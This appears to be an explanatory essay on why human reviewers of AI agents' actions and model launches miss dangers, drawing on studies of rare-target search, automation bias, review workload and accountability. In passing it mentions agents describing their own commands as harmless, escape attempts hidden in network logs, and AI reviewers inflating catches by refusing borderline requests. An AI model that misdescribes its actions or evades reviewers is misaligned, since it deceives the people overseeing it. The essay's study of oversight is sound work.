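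Reviewers also miss dangers because dangers are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target in an image, so it applies to AI approvals only by analogy. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known of these, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Training does not remove the problem, which also affects radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

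In older vigilance experiments, people missed rare signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, by contrast, the image stays until the viewer moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who misses the danger usually had time to see it.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who expect few targets may want stronger evidence before they report one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a motor habit, in which people get so used to answering "no target" that they do it too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention.

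*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, led people to find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also produced more false alarms. Since slowing people down didn't help, haste can't be the whole explanation. That result would fit with mind wandering, because extra time is of little use to someone who isn't paying attention.

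A supervisor who asks questions would probably reduce these misses a little without solving the problem. The size of the benefit depends on how much the misses respond to effort. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated searchers suffer less from the problem. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

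The effect of rare unsafe requests is easy to mistake for the effect of an absent supervisor. Suppose a company finds that its night reviewers, who work without a supervisor, catch a smaller share of unsafe requests than its day reviewers. If unsafe requests are also rarer at night, the night reviewers might do worse even with a supervisor in the room.

### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. The bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether users must answer for the result. A reviewer of AI actions could become less careful because no monitor has raised an alarm, or could believe an agent that describes its own command as harmless.

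In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct answer in 79.7% of cases when the AI's rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which reports these results, also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it carried that label. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be trust in advice of any kind.

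The effect can also be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing an AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, while in 29 the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't change how often these errors occurred, but it seemed to make them larger.

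### The Monash experiment with teachers

An experimenter can test whether people defer to machines in particular by keeping the advice the same and changing only its supposed source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this design with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, graded 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

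A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers were on average 1.39 points off when they believed a colleague had graded the exercise and 1.59 points off when they believed an AI had, an increase of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region, age and other characteristics, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the colleague label. In the lenient version, teachers were on average about 1.9 points off under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

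Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that the AI label made a correction less likely. The 22% refers to the size of the error that remained after teachers had given their own grade, not to a share of teachers.

Expertise did little to protect teachers from the label's influence. The label had a clear effect among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points), those under 51 (0.46) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). It had no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those who rated their skills lower. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the inexperienced ones, so the teachers' results don't show that experts in general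 defer more.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The paper attributes much of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability, but it also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. Perceived responsibility seems to explain another part, since teachers who saw the AI as accountable for its decisions tended to let harsh grades stand. The researchers regard these ratings as only suggestive because they collected them after the grading.

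The design separates trust from the other causes of careless review quite well. Each teacher's result came from a single exercise, so fatigue had little time to build up, and the list of correct answers gave every teacher the knowledge to grade it.

The result fits AI approvals less well than it seems to, because a safety reviewer mainly needs to catch a machine that is too lenient and describes a dangerous action as safe. That resembles the version in which the AI label made no clear difference, although the confidence interval of −0.63 to 0.41 points leaves room for an effect as large as the one on harsh grades. The harsh version is closer to a classifier that blocks a safe command while the reviewer goes along with it, which wastes time but is rarely dangerous.

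### Too little time or knowledge

A reviewer can try hard and still miss the danger. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They could honestly have told a supervisor that they had checked the work, even when they had missed a defect.

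Salerno and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and knowledge. In their survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, but 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed. Time pressure can also discourage review. One interviewee said he had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read any of the agent's code. If his supervisor set that deadline, the supervisor may have made review less likely.

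In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem will grow. To approve each step properly, a user needs to judge it as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can read them, and people who rely on automation for long periods lose some of the skills they need to check it. The argument is based on earlier research rather than an experiment, and better displays could weaken it.

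### A company that doubled its output

Workload can make review less thorough across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, output per engineer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

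| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful review to give and approved the rest without it, much as Turan's model assumes. But a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, and the AI reviewers may already have pointed out the faults.

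Trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to explain the decline. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments than those written by people, although developers merged them faster.

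AI development itself shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only repositories that were active throughout. The same shortage of attention could affect safety approvals, although they differ from code reviews.

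As review thinned at the firm in He and colleagues' study, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Each developer produced more reverts than before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. It is unclear whether this shows that review held up.

A flat revert rate doesn't show that reviewers are still catching the same share of faults, because the number that get through depends on the code as well as on the review. Suppose that 5% of changes are faulty before review and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Then 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. If better AI tools later reduce the share of faulty changes to 3%, reviewers could catch only a third of the faults and the result would still be 2%. The revert rate would stay flat even though the catch rate had fallen by almost half. The new AI reviewers could hide a decline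 in human review in the same way.

Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A security hole that nobody has found causes no revert, and developers can repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes concerned old faults or new ones, though they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop but that they cannot rule out some harm. That seems right, and to find out whether its reviewers still catch faults, a company would have to plant some in the changes they review.

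### Testing for the effect of absence

To separate the effect of a supervisor's absence from these causes, an experimenter would have to hold the workload and the share of unsafe requests fixed and vary only who will ask reviewers about their decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an experiment that could be adapted for this. Its 80 volunteers worked in four groups of 20 and made 12 decisions each, and only the display differed between groups. A test of absence would give every group the same display and vary what they know about their supervisor.

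For example, every reviewer could receive the same 100 requests in the same order, five of them unsafe. The experimenter would assign reviewers at random to three groups, which match the three versions of the Friday night case:

- The first group learns that a named supervisor is away today but will ask them tomorrow to explain some of their decisions.
- The second group has a named supervisor who is available, but who approved everything in the practice round without asking a question.
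- The third group learns only that "safety leadership" is responsible, with no name.

Fatigue, rare dangers and trust in the agent would affect all three groups, so they could not by themselves explain a difference between them. If every group caught 45% of the unsafe requests, the supervisor's absence would not have mattered under these conditions. If the first group caught 60% and the third 45%, expecting questions would have raised the catch rate by 15 percentage points, unless the first group had refused more requests of every kind. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 170 decisions on unsafe requests per group. If each reviewer made five of these decisions, each group would need at least 34 reviewers, and in practice more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

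A careful reader must be able to recognise the unsafe requests, or the test would measure reviewers' knowledge instead of their effort. The experimenter could first give other reviewers plenty of time to check the requests, then drop any they miss. The supervisor must not give hints, since these would raise the catch rate even if no one were accountable for the decision.

Comparing early and late requests would show how supervision and fatigue interact. If the first group did better than the third at the start but no better by the end, expecting questions would have delayed the effect of fatigue without preventing it. The experimenter should record reading time but not fix it, because reading for longer is one way a reviewer who expects questions can be more careful.

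## How effort changes when nobody is watching

A brief search found no experiment like the one just described, in which people oversee AI agents or approve AI releases and only their supervisor's presence varies. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee these systems in real settings.

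Experiments have studied telephone fundraisers, hospital staff, village teachers, factory workers and students in a laboratory game. None of these people approved anything on safety grounds, so the results apply to AI approvals only by analogy.

### Being seen and being asked

Observation means someone can see the work, as it happens or later in a recording. Answerability means someone will ask the worker for reasons. A supervisor in the room usually provides both, but each can exist without the other.

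In the Friday night case, the engineer's supervisor is on a plane and will read her note after he lands, so she is unobserved but answerable. If the company recorded her screen all night but nobody asked her about the recording, she would be observed but not answerable. The same would be true if a colleague at the next desk noticed that she closed the log after ten seconds, since he has no right to demand an explanation.

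An observer also sees only part of a review. The colleague can tell that the log is open and that the engineer is scrolling, but not whether she is thinking about the blocked connection. *Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight, which roughly means how well people think they are checking, what they do, and whether it exposes the defect. An observer mainly sees what people do, so someone watching the busy participants who missed the hidden defects might have been quite satisfied with their reviews.

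Software that monitors reviewers has the same limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring the behaviour of people who oversee agents in order to flag low-quality approvals. Like records of reading time, this could expose very quick approvals but would reveal little about slow ones.

### When reading is worth the effort

A simple model shows how the prospect of blame could affect a reviewer's effort. Suppose she can either read a request carefully or approve it unread. She reads if:

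q × d × (a × L + m) > c

Here q is the fault rate, or the share of requests that are unsafe, and d is the share of those faults that careful reading catches. The chance that someone traces a missed fault to her is a, and L is the penalty she then suffers. Her own concern, m, is how much she wants to prevent the harm even if nobody would blame her. The effort that reading takes is c.

Reading a request always takes effort c, but it prevents a mistake only if the request is unsafe and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability q × d. Each prevented mistake spares her an expected penalty of a × L, plus m for how much she minds the harm itself. We can measure c, L and m in minutes of work, so a penalty of 500 minutes is one she would work 500 extra minutes to avoid.

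Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, careful reading catches 80% of them, the penalty is 500 minutes and reading takes one minute:

| Chance that a missed fault is traced to her | Own concern | Benefit of reading | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 minutes | reads |
| 5% | 0 | 0.2 minutes | skips |
| 5% | 150 minutes | 1.4 minutes | reads |

With these numbers, she catches one fault for every 125 requests she reads, which takes her 125 minutes. If she doesn't care about catching faults herself, she reads only when the chance of being found out is above 25%. If she cares enough to spend more than 125 minutes per catch, she reads even when nobody could blame her.

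A supervisor therefore makes a difference only to a reviewer near the threshold. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe instead of one in 100, each catch takes 1,250 minutes of reading. Even if a reviewer was certain to be blamed and had a concern of 150 minutes, a catch would be worth only 650 minutes to her, so she would skip the request with or without a supervisor. She would also skip it if she knew too little to recognise most faults, because at a fault rate of 1% and a catch rate of 10%, each catch takes 1,000 minutes.

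The model doesn't account for skimming, which still catches the most obvious dangers. It also leaves out the fact that reviewers act on their beliefs about the fault rate and the chance of blame, which may be wrong. Nor does it include the downside of refusing safe requests, which a developer waiting for an answer will notice.

It also covers only blame for faults that come to light. In all three versions of the Friday case, the engineer's name is in the log, so the company could trace a disaster to her whether or not she had a supervisor. A supervisor who asks questions gives her a further reason to read, because he may ask about an approval that caused no trouble at all. If b is the chance that he asks and K is how much she would dislike having no answer, the condition becomes:

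q × d × (a × L + m) + b × K > c

The new term does not shrink when unsafe requests become rarer. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of being asked and would spend 30 minutes to avoid the embarrassment, the term equals 1.5 minutes, which is enough on its own to justify a one-minute check.

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers who can decline an invitation, accept and do the work, or accept and shirk by relying on AI, at some risk of detection. While AI tools are weak, shirking is worse for them than declining, so everyone who accepts does the work. Once the tools become capable enough, the less conscientious reviewers, who used to decline, start accepting and shirking. More people then agree to review, but their average effort falls.

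This result is theoretical and uses no data from real reviewers, but it could apply where AI approvals are voluntary. If an AI tool can write a plausible comment about any log, more members of the engineer's forty-person channel may reply to her, but fewer may have read the log.

### Fundraisers and hidden audits

The effect of the chance of being caught is hard to study because successful cheating normally leaves no record. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) addressed this problem in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, a field experiment at a company that raised donations by telephone. Callers earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they could gain by inventing them. The company checked for false pledges by phoning some of the supposed donors.

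During the experiment, the company varied how much of this checking the callers could notice. It also checked secretly, so the researchers could count false pledges that the callers thought would not be caught.

Some callers recorded more false pledges when they noticed fewer audits, as the model predicts for people with little concern of their own. But a substantial share did not. Those who did tended to think the company treated them poorly.

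This is probably the most relevant workplace experiment, because it changed the perceived chance of detection but kept the work and pay the same. It supports the claim that some people's effort depends on whether they expect to be held accountable for the result. It also suggests that if a group's average catch rate falls when supervisors leave, a few reviewers may account for most of the fall.

The comparison with approvals has weaknesses. A caller who invents a pledge knows she is lying, whereas a reviewer who skips a log can tell herself that the alert is almost certainly false. People who would never commit fraud might skip the log, so approvals could be more sensitive to monitoring than pledges were. The company could also expose a false pledge with one phone call, but someone has to repeat a review to find out whether the reviewer missed a danger.

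### Hand washing in sight of an auditor

Hospitals provide evidence on how being observed affects behaviour when the individual worker has less at stake. Auditors stand on the wards and count how often staff clean their hands, and hospitals publish the compliance rates. Researchers have long suspected that these rates are too high because of the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed.

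*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) measured the effect in two units of a teaching hospital. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked the auditors' movements. Neither the staff nor the auditors knew the study's purpose, according to a summary by the Hartmann Science Center.

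| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same dispensers a week earlier | 1.07 |

Busy times probably do not explain the increase in dispenser use, even though the researchers did not send auditors to the wards at random. A busy hour should also have raised the use of dispensers that the auditors could not see, and the increase began only after the auditors arrived. Srigley and colleagues found the increase in the hallways but no significant change inside patient rooms, which suggests that staff reacted more to being in view than to a general reminder about hygiene.

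The effect also wears off quickly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues studied two transplant wards where auditors openly observed for an hour at a time. In the room closest to the auditor, staff cleaned their hands 9.86 times an hour, compared with 3.98 times without an auditor. The effect was weaker farther away and lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

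An audit can make ordinary behaviour look better than it is. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that, in one phase of a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, human observers saw staff clean their hands on 64.7% of the occasions that called for it. When no observer was present, an electronic system recorded 40.3%. The electronic system ran day and night, so part of the gap may come from differences between shifts.

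The size of the Hawthorne effect is uncertain. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, by Purssell, Drey and colleagues, reviewed nine studies of variable quality. The studies' estimates ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%, so at least one found slightly worse hand hygiene under observation. A typical effect may be well below the threefold increase in the hallways.

A company that tests its AI approval reviewers while they know someone is watching may overestimate how much they catch on an ordinary night. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, so even their low catch rate may be an overestimate.

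There is less reason to expect that watching a reviewer would triple the number of faults she finds. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, requires little judgement and is easy for an auditor to see. A reviewer who notices her supervisor behind her can just as easily show that she is working, by scrolling through the log or running another test, but this may do little to help her find the danger. The dispensers also recorded only how often people used them, not whether the extra uses came when they protected a patient.

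### Cameras and pay in village schools

Auditors' visits are brief, but *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) studied daily observation that continued for years and affected teachers' pay. The researchers worked with Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation that ran about 150 schools in remote villages of Rajasthan, India. Each school had only one teacher, so it closed when that teacher was absent.

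Seva Mandir already had supervisors, but they could visit only occasionally. They scolded teachers they believed were often absent and threatened to dismiss them. When the researchers first checked, in August 2003, the teachers' absence rate was 44%.

The researchers randomly assigned schools to a new scheme or a comparison group. After a few closures, 57 schools remained in the scheme and 56 in the comparison group. Each teacher in the scheme received a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

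A teacher received 500 rupees a month for up to ten valid days and 50 rupees for each further valid day. Teachers in the comparison group received 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. They were given the usual warning that they could lose their jobs for poor attendance, but Seva Mandir did not dismiss anyone during the study.

Over 30 months of unannounced visits, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% of the time in the others. On days when a school was open, teachers in both groups were equally likely to be teaching, so those in the camera schools did not make up for the extra days by working less in class. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Four years after the scheme began, teacher attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72% compared with 61%.

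The scheme changed observation and pay together. The researchers would have liked to give some teachers cameras without linking the photographs to pay, but this was not feasible, so they used the pay rule to separate the two effects.

A teacher who has been ill and has worked only five days by the 21st of the month will receive 500 rupees whether he attends every remaining day or stays at home, because full attendance would only bring him to ten days. The camera still records each absence, but he has no money to gain until the next month begins. Attendance jumped on the first of the month among teachers in his position, but not among those who had already passed ten days, for whom the financial incentive hardly changed. If the recording alone had brought teachers to school, there would have been no reason for this jump.

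The researchers then modeled how teachers decide each day whether to work. They estimated most versions of the model using data from only the camera schools. When they set the financial incentive to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, whose data they had held out. The money could therefore explain the whole difference in attendance between the groups, in which case the recording itself had little effect.

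That conclusion assumes that teachers did not fear dismissal whenever they worked fewer than ten days in a month. Such fear would have followed the same calendar as the pay, so the researchers could not have separated the effects of the two. They consider it unlikely because Seva Mandir judged teachers on a year or more of attendance. The study would also overstate the benefit if missing out discouraged teachers in the comparison group, who knew about the cameras.

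In terms of the reading model, the cameras raised a, the chance that an absence was discovered, and the pay rule set L, the penalty. Raising a has almost no effect if L is close to zero. A company that records every approval but never acts on the records may therefore be in much the same position as Seva Mandir would have been with cameras and flat pay. The pay rule also depended on the cameras, because without them nobody could have counted the days worked.

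The result applies less well to judgement in one respect. The hard part of a teacher's work was coming to school, and once there, she taught about as much as anyone else. A reviewer can easily open a log, but understanding it is hard. A bonus for each opened log would probably lead reviewers to open more logs without understanding them any better.

### When control reduces effort

Control can weaken a reviewer's own concern. The reading model assumes that this concern stays the same, so a higher chance of blame can only encourage her. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the effect of control in a two-player laboratory game. An agent chooses how much to do for a principal, who can first either impose a minimum or leave the decision entirely to the agent.

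Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. When asked about the minimum, most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a signal of distrust. The overall effect on the principal did not consistently rise or fall as control became stronger.

In an invented example, four agents would freely contribute 0, 20, 30 and 50 units, an average of 25. With a low minimum of 5, the first must contribute 5, but the others take offence and contribute only 10, 15 and 30. The average falls to 15 because the 5 units gained from the first agent don't make up for the 45 lost from the others. With a minimum of 30, everyone contributes 30, and the principal is better off than with no control.

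The same could happen to a reviewer. Suppose the engineer has a 5% chance of being blamed and a concern of 150 minutes, so the benefit of reading is 1.4 minutes and she reads. Her company then introduces checks that raise the chance of blame to 15%. If she resents the checks and her own concern drops to 40 minutes, the benefit of reading falls to 0.92 minutes and she stops reading.

A drop that large may be uncommon. *Hidden Costs of Control*, a later paper with almost the same title, reports three repetitions of the low and medium levels of control with 364 subjects. The results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. It seems safest to conclude that control sometimes reduces goodwill, by an amount that varies between groups of people.

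The game also tests something other than observation, because the principal set a lower limit on the agent's choice and did not watch anyone. The closest equivalent in AI approvals would be a rule that reviewers must keep each log open for at least two minutes. Someone who used to spend ten minutes on a difficult log might start to treat two as enough. A reviewer could also meet the rule while reading her email, since it only requires the log to be open.

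### Curtains in a phone factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found that workers can produce more when their managers see less of them. He studied a very large mobile phone factory in China, where managers could watch the assembly lines across an open floor. Students who worked on the lines as undercover researchers learned that workers had found faster ways to do some tasks. The workers used these methods when they were alone and went back to the official ones when a manager came near.

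Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15% and stayed higher over the following months. He attributes the gain to workers being free to try out improvements and solve small problems without having to hide what they were doing or explain it to a passing manager.

The workers still had some supervision, because those behind the same curtain could see one another and the factory could count the phones they produced. The curtain hid their methods from the managers. If it had also hidden their results, the workers might have used their privacy to rest.

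Safety reviewers may also have good methods that look bad to an observer. An experienced engineer might ignore most of a network log and go straight to the two fields that would reveal an escape attempt. If her supervisor expects to see her working through a checklist, she may do that instead and have less time for those two fields. In the reading model, being watched would then make a check take more effort or lower its catch rate.

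But a company cannot count the dangers its reviewers catch the way a factory counts phones, and it could not tell Ruth from Tom by their approval rates. If it gave its reviewers the same privacy as the factory workers, it usually could not measure whether they used that privacy well unless it also planted known faults in their queues.

### What decides the direction

One condition is whether the observer can see what the organisation wants to improve. Hospital auditors and cameras recorded nearly all of the behaviour that the hospital wanted to increase. The factory managers saw whether workers followed the official method, but the real aim was output. Reviewing is more like the factory work, because the visible part of a review is a poor guide to how much the reviewer would catch.

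Consequences matter too, though the experiments differ on how much. In the schools, attendance seems to have depended on money. In the hospitals, seeing an auditor was enough to get people to clean their hands, perhaps because doing so takes so little effort that slight embarrassment outweighs it. By this reasoning, a supervisor who walks past might get a reviewer to read a one-line command, but would be unlikely to get them to spend an hour on a long log.

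Workers' existing motives also seem to matter. Many fundraisers stayed honest when they noticed fewer audits. A company gains little by watching people like them, and may even lose something if they feel insulted. AI safety staff may well include many such people, since some chose the work because they worry about the dangers. However, none of the experiments tested such a group, and concern for safety may fade after dozens of harmless prompts in a day.

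These conditions suggest that a supervisor's absence affects some approvals more than others. Permission prompts usually have such a low fault rate that the reading model predicts little care even with a supervisor present, unless the supervisor also asks about approvals that went well. Absence can matter more for a model launch. Suppose that reviewing the risk file takes 40 hours, that one file in five hides a serious problem and that careful reading finds half of these problems. Finding one problem then takes 400 hours on average, or ten working weeks. A reviewer who believed she had an even chance of losing her job over a missed problem would read the file if keeping the job were worth more than 20 weeks of work to her. If a reorganisation cut that chance to one in twenty, the job would have to be worth more than 200 weeks, and she might well sign the file unread unless she cared about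 the risks herself.

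## How having to justify a decision changes it

In the reading model, a supervisor's question is something unpleasant that a reviewer can avoid by reading the request. But she can also prepare by guessing what her supervisor wants to hear, or refuse the request to avoid being blamed for approving it. Only some of these responses make the approval safer.

Accountability here means the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) breaks it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. A company that writes "the reviewer is accountable for this approval" into its procedures has specified only who must answer.

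Suppose Agnes reviews training-run alerts within sight of a manager who never asks about her decisions. Leo reviews the same kind of alerts alone at night, but he signs each decision, and every Wednesday his supervisor picks one from the previous week and asks him to defend it.

Agnes and Leo both receive a forty-page log with an odd network address on page 31. Agnes can satisfy her manager by scrolling to the end. Leo doesn't know which decision his supervisor will ask him to justify, so he has a reason to make sure he can explain the address. He has no reason to look busy, so he can go back to his book if he finds the answer in five minutes.

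### Questions about the method and about the result

Leo's supervisor could ask what he checked, which explanations he considered and what would have made him refuse. This is process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision. Under outcome accountability, the supervisor would judge Leo by what happened after he approved the run.

When harm is rare, a supervisor learns little about a reviewer from outcomes. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, and one in ten approved unsafe requests causes damage that somebody notices. A reviewer who approves 500 requests unread still has about a 61% chance of a clean record, compared with about 90% for one who reads them all and catches 80% of the unsafe ones.

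Refusals are even harder to judge by their outcomes. If Leo stops a run, nobody finds out what it would have done. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar problem for intelligence analysts, whose sound warnings can look mistaken because policymakers acted on them.

People can also manipulate the outcomes they are judged on. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. According to Tetlock and Mellers, they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company. An AI reviewer that had to show a certain number of catches could similarly reach it by refusing many borderline requests and calling them dangerous.

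Process accountability can go wrong too. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that it becomes a ritual in which analysts put their energy into convincing superiors of their rigour. Leo might learn to write an impressive account of a log he had skimmed. Another review, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, finds that experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of process accountability and that their research has blind spots.

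Supervisors of AI approvals probably have to rely mostly on questions about the process, because informative outcomes are too rare. These questions help only if the supervisor knows enough to notice a bad answer. A supervisor who cannot read a network log can ask Leo whether he checked the odd address, but can't tell whether his explanation makes sense.

### When accountability improves thinking

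Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how accountability affects judgements and choices. In their account, it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking under three conditions:

- People learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion.
- They do not know the views of the person who will question them.
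- That person is interested in how they reach the decision more than in which decision they reach.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the person they answer to, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows how much the audience matters. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew the other person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views.

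Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and the other half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who recognised two sides without connecting them scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
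|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Before taking a position, people thought in the most complex way if they expected to discuss it with someone whose views they didn't know. They seemed to be looking for objections that the other person might raise. After taking a position, people who expected to justify it thought in simpler terms than those who expected no conversation, and seemed to be collecting reasons why they were right.

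Every accountable participant knew about the conversation from the start, so a late announcement does not explain the lower scores in the last column. The scores also don't show that these people decided carelessly, because the researchers recorded only what they thought after committing themselves. The closest equivalent in AI approvals is a reviewer who approves a run and then writes down her reasons, and her note may reveal little about how she weighed the evidence.

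The experiment bears on AI approvals only by analogy. There is no correct answer on capital punishment, so more complex thinking was not necessarily better. Even the highest average score was only about 2 out of 7. Tetlock and Mellers also mention research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by barely relevant information. Because his supervisor could ask about any line of the log, Leo might take every line seriously and give the odd address too little weight.

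### Pleasing, defending and refusing

When people know their audience's views, they may shift their own towards them. The 1989 experiment measured opinions on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more liberal. Participants who expected no conversation averaged 4.80, those who expected to meet a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected to meet a conservative averaged 4.37.

This happened only when participants had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had thought it likely that people would shift automatically, but the result suggested that participants had tried to see the issue from the other person's side. A reviewer who knows that her boss wants a model launched might do the same. She could think about the launch for hours, sincerely come to share his view, and write a note full of reasons.

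*Do the Right Thing* offers some evidence from a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The condition that the audience's views are unknown is hard to meet at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people usually know the managers or voters they answer to. An engineer at an AI company almost certainly knows that her boss would like the run to finish on time. But she may not know what he thinks of a particular alert, and if he doesn't share his opinion until she has decided, she can't simply adopt it.

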